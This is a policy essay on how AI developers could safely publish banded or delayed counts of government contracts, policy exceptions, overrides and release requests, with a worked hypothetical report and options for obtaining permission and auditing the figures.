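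The US government's own reports give some small numbers as bands and others exactly. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must give certain estimates below 500 as "fewer than 500". These include the number of identifiers (phone numbers and email addresses) collected with pen registers, which record who contacted whom but not what they said. The number of orders, however, must be exact. For 2023, the Director's office (ODNI) reported no pen-register orders, so it gave the number of identifiers as 0 instead of "fewer than 500". A band would have been pointless, because the count of orders already showed that the number was zero. For 2025, ODNI reported one order with one target. The government is therefore willing to publish an exact count of one for the whole country, though a count of one for a named company would reveal more.

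### Waiting, and adding years together

A longer delay is the best remedy when a secret loses its value quickly. A request to postpone a model's release, for example, is much less sensitive once customers are using the model. The Government Analysis Function, the UK civil service's network of analysts, notes in its guidance that older data may be less risky because the population they describe changes.

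Contracts change more slowly. If most of a developer's contracts last five years, an exact count for 2027 published in 2030 would still be a fairly good guide to its business in 2030. Delay also weakens accountability. If readers learn of an override three years later, the leaders responsible may have left. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a band straight away and the exact number later.

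A developer with small counts can add several years together, so that 2, 0 and 1 requests in three successive years become a single total of 3. This hides when the requests came, but also whether they were becoming more frequent. The periods must not overlap. If the developer reported 3 for 2027 to 2029 and 4 for 2028 to 2030, readers would know that 2030 had exactly one more request than 2027. The method works only for events such as requests, because adding up the contracts in force at the end of each year would count a three-year contract three times.

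### Pooling across companies

Several developers could give their figures to an independent body, which would publish only the total. If five developers reported 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 overrides, the body would publish 4.

The developers themselves pose the main danger, because each can subtract its own number from the combined total. If only two take part, each learns the other's figure exactly. Hundepool and colleagues explain that statisticians therefore usually require at least three contributors. Even then, two companies that share their figures can work out the third company's, as can a lawyer who advises both.

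One large contributor can also make a total unsafe to publish. Suppose five developers have 40, 4, 2, 1 and 1 classified contracts, totalling 48. The developer with 4 knows that the others have 44 between them, so the largest has at most 44, which is only 10 per cent above the true number. For such cases, the handbook recommends subtracting the two largest contributions from the total and withholding the total if the remainder is less than a set percentage of the largest. Here the remainder is 4, or 10 per cent of 40, so a threshold of 15 per cent would block publication. The body has to keep its threshold secret, because knowing it would help developers estimate each other's figures.

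Very low totals can also reveal individual companies' figures. If the pooled number of overrides is 1, the company responsible learns that none of the others had any. A pooled total of zero reveals every company's figure, though few would object to that.

Pooling protects individual customers well, but it defeats much of the purpose of a report on a company's conduct. If one developer had four overrides and four others had none, readers couldn't tell which was responsible, and all five would share the blame. Pooling therefore makes little sense for overrides, but it is reasonable for classified contracts, where readers mainly want to know how far the industry works with intelligence agencies.

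### Yes-or-no answers

A developer can also give a yes-or-no answer instead of a number, for example to the question "Did leaders override a reviewer's finding this year?" The answer conveys at most one bit of information on average. If readers think there is a 10 per cent chance of an override, the average is about 0.5 bits, but a "yes" conveys about 3.3 bits.

A yes-or-no answer suits rare events. But once the answer is "yes", the developer can override 50 more findings without changing it. If the answer is "yes" every year, readers also can't tell whether matters are improving. A yes-or-no answer works best alongside a band. For example, a developer that reports 1-4 exceptions could also say whether any of them concerns the use of force.

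### Why a count needs a measure of severity

The number of surveillance orders can be a poor guide to how much information the government collects. The government reported one pen-register order in 2024 and one in 2025, each with a single target. The 2024 order yielded 30,301 identifiers and the 2025 order yielded 19,484, a drop of more than a third.

A large increase can also mislead. The National Security Agency often hides Americans' identities in its intelligence reports and later reveals some of them to other agencies that ask. It revealed 12,873 identities in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure, and many of the identities in such a report could belong to the intended victims. Without that explanation, readers would probably have thought the agency had become much more intrusive.

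A developer's figures have the same problem. One override might concern a missing form or a system that selects targets without enough human control. Breaking down each count by severity would distinguish these cases, but there may be too few to break down. If a developer has one override and only one known defence customer, a breakdown by type of agency could identify that customer.

Merging categories doesn't always help. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, statisticians merge three of the four age groups in a table of women claiming benefits. This removes much of the detail but leaves counts of 1 and 2 in the oldest group. A developer that merged "use of force" with "surveillance" would similarly lose the distinction readers most wanted, and would still report its single override as a count of 1.

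It is better to give each figure only the breakdown that matters most. Overrides should be broken down by the standard the reviewer thought the contract broke, because the standards belong to the developer and don't identify a customer. Exceptions should be broken down by the ban the developer relaxed. Neither figure should also be broken down by agency.

Reporting denominators also helps. A count of one override could mean that leaders overruled one of the reviewers' five breach findings and accepted the other four, or that they overruled the only finding.

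A percentage can reveal the exact number that a band is meant to hide. Suppose a developer reports 10-19 contracts and adds that 24 per cent of them are classified. The only fraction with a denominator in that range that rounds to 24 per cent is 4/17, so a reader can work out that the developer has 17 contracts and that 4 are classified. A developer should print a denominator as a number or a band, and never publish a percentage of a figure that it wants to hide.

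### A specimen report

Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, has 17 national security contracts. Nine are public, all of them unclassified. Four are classified, and the agencies behind them have agreed that Larkfield may count them. Larkfield has granted 3 exceptions to its usage policy. In the past year, its leaders made 1 override, and officials made 2 requests to delay a release.

| Annual report for 2027 | True number (not published) | Bands of 100 | Narrower bands |
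|---|---|---|---|
| National security contracts in force on 31 December | 17 | 0-99 | 10-19 |
| Classified contracts among them | 4 | 0-99 | 1-4 |
| Usage-policy exceptions in force on 31 December | 3 | 0-99 | 1-4 |
| Overrides during the year | 1 | 0-99 | 1-4 |
| Requests to delay a release during the year | 2 | 0-99 | 1-4 |

Both versions include the same note every year: "This report excludes any contract whose existence is classified and anything required under FISA, whether or not there is any."

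With bands of 100, a citizen learns that Larkfield has fewer than 100 in every category, which is useful only if someone has claimed that it has hundreds. A developer with no government work could publish the same five lines. A foreign intelligence service could learn more from Larkfield's press releases, and a rival learns nothing that helps it compete.

The narrower bands tell each reader much more:

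| Line | A citizen | A rival | A foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: 10-19 | Larkfield has between one and ten contracts that aren't public | There are customers it hasn't heard of and could try to win | There are customers it hasn't identified |
| Classified: 1-4 | Larkfield does classified work, which makes up between 5 and 40 per cent of its national security contracts | Larkfield can compete for classified work | Larkfield's staff and systems are worth spying on |
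| Exceptions: 1-4 | The public usage policy doesn't apply in full to every agency | Larkfield will negotiate its rules, so it may have to offer similar terms | At least one agency has permission to go beyond the public policy |
| Overrides: 1-4 | Leaders overruled a reviewer at least once | Some of Larkfield's staff may be unhappy and open to a job offer | Some of Larkfield's staff may be unhappy and open to recruitment as sources |
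| Requests: 1-4 | Officials tried to influence when a model came out | A late model may have worried officials | An unreleased model may have capabilities worth stealing |

A citizen gains most from the lines on exceptions and overrides, which are about Larkfield's conduct. A foreign service learns very little from them, because neither line names an agency or describes a use. An override could plausibly suggest that an employee is unhappy, but a foreign service could find unhappy employees more easily on social media.

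The line on classified contracts helps a foreign intelligence service only if Larkfield has never acknowledged such work. If the company has already announced that its models run on classified networks, as OpenAI did in 2026, the band adds almost nothing to what the service already knows.

The last line is the riskiest. If everyone knows that Larkfield has only one model close to release, a foreign service can infer from a report of 1-4 requests which model to steal and that American officials are worried about it. A rival could draw the same conclusion and change its launch plans. Citizens also have a strong interest in this line, so delaying it would be better than widening its band.

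Larkfield should therefore treat each line according to the harm it could do, instead of using the same bands throughout:

| Line | Published figure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified contracts | 13 | At once |
| Classified contracts | 1-9 | At once |
| Usage-policy exceptions | 3 | At once |
| Overrides | 1, out of 5 findings of a breach | At once |
| Requests to delay a release | 2 | After one year |

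This version is more useful than either of the others. It gives the exact number of unclassified contracts, if Larkfield's customers allow it, but omits the overall total so that readers can't work out the number of classified ones. The new figure of five findings shows that leaders usually accepted the reviewers' judgement. After a year, the two models that officials asked Larkfield to delay will probably be on sale.

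Publishing the exact number of exceptions carries a small risk. If it rose from 3 to 4 in a year when Larkfield announced one new agency customer, readers would suspect that the agency had received special terms. That might embarrass the agency, but it wouldn't reveal the terms. An agency with a stronger reason for secrecy could ask Larkfield before signing to publish a band instead.

The band for classified contracts is wider than before because 4 is at the top of 1-4. One more contract would have moved Larkfield into the next band, and a press report about the new deal would then have given readers the exact count. With 1-9, Larkfield can sign five more before the band changes. But it shouldn't choose the wider band only after seeing that its number is near a boundary, because a reader who guessed the reason would learn what the band was supposed to hide. Developers should agree on common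 bands before any of them publishes.

Larkfield should also test the draft before publication. It can give the draft, its earlier reports and press coverage to an employee who doesn't know the true figures, and ask them to work those figures out. Statisticians call this intruder testing. The employee should repeat the exercise with several invented versions of next year's report, since a figure that is safe on its own may reveal the true number when combined with the next one.

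## Getting permission to publish, and checking the figures

Some of Larkfield's customers could forbid it to publish the figures, however good the report's design. Asking for permission could also annoy those customers, which would benefit Larkfield's competitors. If Larkfield did publish, readers couldn't inspect the contracts, so they would have to decide whether to believe the figures.

### Why the companies of 2013 had a stronger hand

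The five companies that sued in 2013 had received secret demands they did not want, and none of them risked losing sales to the FBI by publishing how many they had received. It made sense for them to sue together because they all had foreign customers to reassure and a ruling for one would have helped the others.

AI developers sell to the government and often compete for the same contracts. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. Memorandum 11, a presidential directive on national security, instructs defence and intelligence agencies to quickly bring in models from several vendors and depend less on any one of them, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

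Suppose two equally good developers compete for a $200 million contract, so each has an expected revenue of $100 million. If only one insists on the right to include the contract in its published count, and this cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent, its expected revenue falls by $20 million. If both insist, their chances stay equal and neither loses expected revenue.

Developers could break antitrust law if they jointly insist on a transparency clause. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a group of Washington defence lawyers had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers were trying to change public policy. A court might be more lenient about a transparency clause than about a price, but developers should get legal advice before agreeing to turn down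 contracts together. Suing or lobbying together, as the companies did in 2013, is much safer.

So the 2014 settlement is a poor guide to how developers could win the right to publish counts of contracts and exceptions, but a better guide for model demands. Anthropic did not want the export-control directive of June 2026, just as Google had not wanted a FISA order, and any developer could receive the next directive. Even then, a developer that complains about a demand may be hoping for a contract from the same administration.

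Sellers have one advantage over the companies of 2013, which is that they can refuse to sign. A company that receives a FISA order has to comply unless a court sets the order aside.

### Who else could apply pressure

Foreign customers have the strongest reason to ask about model demands, because the June directive cut them off from two models overnight. A European bank could require a half-yearly count of release and access demands as a condition of buying a model. That requirement would be the closest equivalent to the commercial pressure of 2013. The bank has much less reason to care how many exceptions the US Army holds.

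Employees care more about exceptions. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Alex Turner tried and failed to win limits on Google's Pentagon work in 2026, which suggests that staff now have less influence. But asking for a count is a smaller request than asking for a contract to be cancelled. Employees could start with overrides, because a company can record its own leaders' decisions without a customer's consent.

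Investors are more likely to ask how much revenue depends on the government, since the ban on Anthropic showed how suddenly a developer can lose that business. Investors' votes have limited effect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Meta, where founders control most of the voting power.

Congress can demand figures in hearings or require them by law. Outside groups can't force an answer, but they can keep raising the subject until Congress acts. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President on 9 September to publish the framework for early access to models, but the government was still withholding key documents two months later.

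### Five routes to permission

The routes are in rough order of difficulty.

| Route | Who has to agree | Do competitors face the same terms? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause in each contract | One agency and one developer | No | Takes years to cover existing contracts |
| One agreement with several developers | The government and the developers | Yes, if they sign | Officials can withdraw it |
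| A shared industry template | The developers | Yes, if they adopt it | Gives nobody permission to publish |
| A procurement rule | The officials who write contracting rules | Yes, all bidders | Doesn't cover model demands |
| A statute | Congress and the President | Yes | Slow and uncertain |

A contract clause could let the developer include the contract, any exceptions in it and any review findings in published totals that don't identify the agency, the price or the use. The clause should apply to resellers and remain in force after the contract ends.

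A developer that adds the clause one contract at a time will publish a misleading series of counts. Suppose it has 16 two-year agreements, four come up for renewal every half-year, and three of those four customers accept the clause each time. Its published count would rise from 3 to 6, 9 and then 12 over two years, even though it had won no new business. It should ask all its customers for an amendment at the start, or wait to publish until every agreement has come up for renewal.

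The 2014 letter set the same terms for five companies at once, so none of them suffered for accepting it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI) shows that such a joint agreement is still possible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord sets out voluntary safety practices, and a similar text could let every signatory publish the same lines about its government work.

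The agreement would need to reach beyond those six, because Amazon and Palantir, which supply Claude to the Pentagon, did not sign. The government would also need to find authority for it outside section 1874, because subsection (c) covers only surveillance demands. Officials could withdraw the agreement as easily as they could have withdrawn the 2014 letter.

**An industry template.** The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, already runs a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers. In its submission, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers set questions about how it identifies risks, tests models and secures its systems, mostly in prose and occasionally with just "yes". The questions on risk and security don't cover government contracts, exceptions or demands, and the answers would be hard to compare between companies.

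The OECD is piloting version 2.0, so this is a good time to propose a page of numbers with fixed definitions. Settling the definitions will be hard, because a developer with one huge agreement will want to count agreements, while a developer with many small ones will want a different measure. An industry body could resolve these disputes. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release.

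A template can't release a developer from a secrecy clause, but it lets readers see which companies left a line blank.

**A procurement rule.** Officials could write the disclosure clause into all federal AI contracts, which would remove the $20 million penalty in the earlier example. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction on "any lawful use" shows how quickly a department can change its standard terms. It also suggests that the Pentagon's present leaders want developers to have less say over military use, so they are unlikely to add the clause voluntarily. Memorandum 11 gives reformers an opening by ordering national security agencies to review, within 120 days, how they buy AI. A new rule would have to mention other transaction agreements explicitly, or it might not cover deals like those of 2025.

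Congress could pass a statute giving developers a right to publish that overrides contrary contract terms, as section 1874 overrides nondisclosure requirements. The statute should set a deadline for agencies to object and forbid them to punish a developer for using the right. Without the ban on punishment, an agency could let a developer publish and then respond by buying from another company.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, offers a partial model. It requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them redact these documents to protect national security, among other reasons. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years.

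The duty to keep the full text would work well for counts, because it preserves the evidence needed to check them later. The duty to describe a redaction would work less well than a fixed note like Larkfield's, because a description that appeared in only one report would reveal a new secret contract. No state can authorise a company to publish figures the federal government has classified, so the company would need federal permission.

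Congress has several proposals to work from. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law. A bipartisan draft from the same month would temporarily override some of those state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Either could include a section on developers' dealings with government, but that section would have to be newly written, since SB 53 covers dangerous models rather than the customers who buy them.

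A developer should begin with contract clauses and a template, because it can work on both now. The definitions would then be ready if the government later offered a joint agreement.

### The case against publishing

The government would first object that published counts help adversaries. Developers can avoid most of that danger by leaving out contracts whose existence is secret and using bands and delays for other sensitive lines. Agencies should approve the lines and bands once, before the first report, rather than approve the figures each year. If an official could remove a line whenever its number became awkward, a foreign intelligence service could learn from the gap when to look more closely.

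Retaliation is a more serious worry. The government could stop buying from a developer, as it did with Anthropic. It can also cut off the developer's other customers, as it showed with the June export controls, which the Center for American Progress called unprecedented.

A developer can lower the risk of retaliation by publishing the same line items on the same dates every year, starting before any dispute. An agency would find it harder to treat a routine January report as an attack, and if it punished the developer for publishing, a judge would recognise that more easily. The developer can also start by reporting only contracts, and add refused requests once other companies report them too. These steps don't stop an agency from quietly choosing another supplier, so a developer that depends heavily on government work should get the contract clause before it publishes.

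Critics of the industry would object that the figures offer false reassurance. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Khlaaf was talking about the risk forecasts developers had promised the Pentagon, but the point applies equally to a count of overrides, because the leaders who overrule a reviewer also control the report.

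Khlaaf is right about the conflict, but it is a reason to check the figures rather than leave them unpublished. Outsiders can test a figure against other evidence only if it is published. The objection is strongest against a report whose bands are so wide that the reported band could never change. That lets a company call itself transparent without giving anything up, and readers would be better off if the company published nothing and had to explain why.

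### Whether the government should report instead

Governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for what their agencies do with AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), which announced a programme in August to support official oversight bodies, takes this view and states that OpenAI has no oversight role over the government, "nor should it". Elected officials and the institutions set up for the purpose should judge whether an agency acted lawfully.

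Over the next year, OpenAI plans to give such bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also help them try out tools that reconstruct an AI-assisted decision from the inputs, outputs and software involved. The bodies will control the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials will see.

The programme could help an inspector who now reviews thousands of automated decisions by hand, but its main shortcoming is that it gives the public no new figures. It is also small, at 2.5 per cent of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement, and part of the money will go towards the use of OpenAI's own products. Inspectors may also use OpenAI's tools to examine OpenAI's models, though the company says the tools will work with other models where feasible.

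The government's own reporting on AI has a large gap in national security, where the public most needs it. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish theirs, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. Toh and Ayoub report that the military's unclassified AI spending covered more than 800 projects by 2023, so the Defense Department's inventory would probably be long.

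In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office tried a partial solution by telling agencies to publish totals for AI uses they didn't have to list individually, including the Pentagon's. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, but it is still a useful precedent for publishing totals when the underlying list isn't safe to publish.

Even a complete inventory would leave out some of what a developer knows. It might show that the Army uses Claude for translation, but not that Anthropic had relaxed a ban for the Army, or that Anthropic's leaders had overruled a reviewer to do so. Those are the company's decisions, and OpenAI's argument about oversight of the government doesn't apply to them.

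The two kinds of report are most useful together, because readers can compare them to find omissions they couldn't detect from either one alone. Suppose five developers report a total of 60 customer relationships with federal agencies, counting an agency once for each developer it uses, and the government reports 75 using the same definition. Readers would know that somebody had missed at least 15, perhaps because of sales through resellers.

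### How to check a number that readers can't inspect

An auditor can examine the contracts and tell the public whether the count is right. This is simpler than auditing a model's safety because it mostly needs people who can read contracts and follow payments, but auditors will still need access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous outside verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and finds that even the best current assessments of AI companies make too little use of such information.

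The auditor should begin with payments received from agencies and resellers and trace each one to the developer's list of contracts. Starting from the list would catch an invented contract but never a missing one. Free access leaves no payment to trace, so the auditor should also check which government accounts are active.

Checking only a sample is risky when there are few agreements. Suppose a developer has 40 government agreements, and exceptions in four of them are missing from its log. An auditor who reads ten agreements at random has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one agreement has missing exceptions, the chance falls to 25 per cent. The auditor should read all 40, which is a modest job compared with auditing a large company's accounts.

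For classified contracts, the auditor needs both a security clearance and the agency's agreement that the auditor has a "need to know". Twitter's lawyer passed the background check but never saw the government's evidence. The developer should therefore name the auditor, or at least the auditor's role, in the contract.

The auditor also needs the right to disagree in public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown how this can work when a company keeps some evidence secret. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had also secured the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on that evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the findings, but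 it decides what falls within the agreed categories of sensitive information.

An auditor of the counts could answer the same two questions every year: whether its count matched the developer's, and whether anyone kept it from seeing a record it asked for. If the audit doesn't cover contracts whose existence is secret, the auditor's statement needs the same fixed note as the developer's report.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, can compare a developer's list with the agency's own files. In a similar check in 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general compared a sample of FBI case files with the database the bureau used for its reports to Congress. The files contained about 17 per cent more national security letters than the database, which no outsider could have discovered. But each inspector general covers only one department, so a developer with customers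 in five departments would need five to cooperate. Their independence has also been less secure since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

**Congressional committees.** The intelligence and armed services committees could receive exact figures in private, including those for contracts left out of the public total. A joint statement from a committee's senior Republican and senior Democrat that the public report was consistent with those figures would make the report much more credible. However, Guariglia (2026), an EFF analyst, told a House subcommittee that excessive classification and broad protection for vendors' commercial information both obstruct congressional oversight. A developer can't fix excessive classification, but it can remove much of the second obstacle by agreeing in advance to let committees see its commercial terms.

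**Signed certification.** The chief executives of US public companies must certify their financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. No such law covers a voluntary report on government work. A named executive's signature would still help, especially if the statement listed the records that staff had searched. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it would have a stronger case against a precise signed claim than against a vague one. The signature is worth little unless the executive is cleared to see every contract in the total.

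**Later comparison with documents.** The Intercept waited about 14 months for the Pentagon agreements, so this check is slow, but a developer that expects it has a reason to be careful. The developer can strengthen the check by publishing a hash with each report. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code. If Larkfield published the hash of its list of unclassified agreements in 2028 and released the list in 2033, anyone could confirm that it hadn't altered the list in between. Larkfield should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an outsider who could guess most of a short list could try possible versions until one produced the same code. The hash would not prove that the original list was complete, so Larkfield would still need an auditor.

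### Whether the White House accord's auditors could do it

The six companies that signed the accord have to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the accord gives those auditors a different job. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
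- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into other systems, not counts of contracts or exceptions. The White House's December statement describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore comply fully without showing its auditor any government contracts.

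Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

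A company could hire the same auditor to check its counts under a separate contract. This would save time, because the auditor would already know the company and have access to its offices, but the company would need to reassess conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. That rule is sensible for a safety audit but too narrow for a count of government work, where ties to the government also matter. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, helps governments deploy AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An agency that disliked an audit of its exceptions could take its business away from Accenture too.

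The same concern applies to the officials in charge. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines, and that Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic, is a vice chair. They represent some of the customers that a developer's report would count. If the task force chose the auditors or set their scope, readers would have good reason to doubt a finding that the government had made few demands.

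Funding the checks raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including with funding. Government funding would be reasonable for testing whether a model is dangerous, but it would be a poor way to pay for checks on the government's own requests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also raises the question of how far the government might need to classify the findings of any new oversight body. Developers should settle that question before the first audit, because an auditor that finds an error and can't mention it gives readers false confidence.

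### True figures that mislead

A report might give readers the wrong impression even if an auditor confirms every number in it. The table lists seven statements that a developer could truthfully publish, with an example of what each might hide.

| Published statement | What might also be true | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| "We have one agreement with the US government" | Twelve agencies use the model through it | The number of agencies, including those served by resellers |
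| "We granted no exceptions to our usage policy" | The company deleted the relevant bans last year | The old policy, and a count against it |
| "We received no binding orders about our models" | Officials made five informal requests, and the company agreed to all of them | Informal requests, and changes made after talks with officials |
| "Reviewers approved 95 per cent of our contracts" | They approved 19 small contracts and rejected the largest, which leaders signed anyway | The number of overrides |
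| "Government work is under 1 per cent of revenue" | Agencies pay $1 for access and use the model heavily | The government's share of use |
| "Requests from officials fell by half" | The company now counts models affected instead of requests | A note on definitions, and last year's figure on the new basis |
| "An independent auditor verified this report" | The auditor checked only the sums | The auditor's own statement of what it examined |

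Any of these might have an innocent explanation. A company may change a definition because the old one was bad, and small contracts are usually easier to approve. Readers should be most suspicious when a definition changes and a number improves in the same report, or when a line disappears. They can ask the developer for the figure calculated the old way, which it should have on hand because it needed the same records for the previous report.
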